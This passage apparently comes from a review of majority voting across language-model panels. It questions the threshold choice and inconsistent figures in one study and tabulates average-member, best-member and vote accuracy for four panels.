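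The mechanism is sound, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Kamen and Kamen chose the cut-off of 0.65 on the same texts they used to measure the result, and a cut-off of 0.75 would have given 0.81 instead of 0.92. Some figures also don't fit their definitions. By their formula, a category's score can't exceed the share of models that chose it, yet in their worked example a category chosen by six of the ten models scores 0.79. Their accuracy measure, as defined, can't exceed recall, but several of the reported values do.

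Four of the panels in this section have enough data to compare the average member, the best member and the vote. The fourth is a group of five that Fortuna and Bertalanič chose from their eight strongest models. They picked the best of the 56 possible groups on a random half of the questions, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten such splits. The group they picked most often included gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker SmolLM3 3B.

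| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council, one model with three inputs | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Kohli, nine judges on MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, five models | 61.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% |

Every vote beats its average member. The last panel gains the most, 22 points, but still loses to its best member, which is almost 26 points above the average. The city council system gains only two points but beats its best member, which is about one point above the average. Similar accuracy does not guarantee a gain. The three stock-picking models were right about equally often, but their vote added nothing because they almost always gave the same answer.
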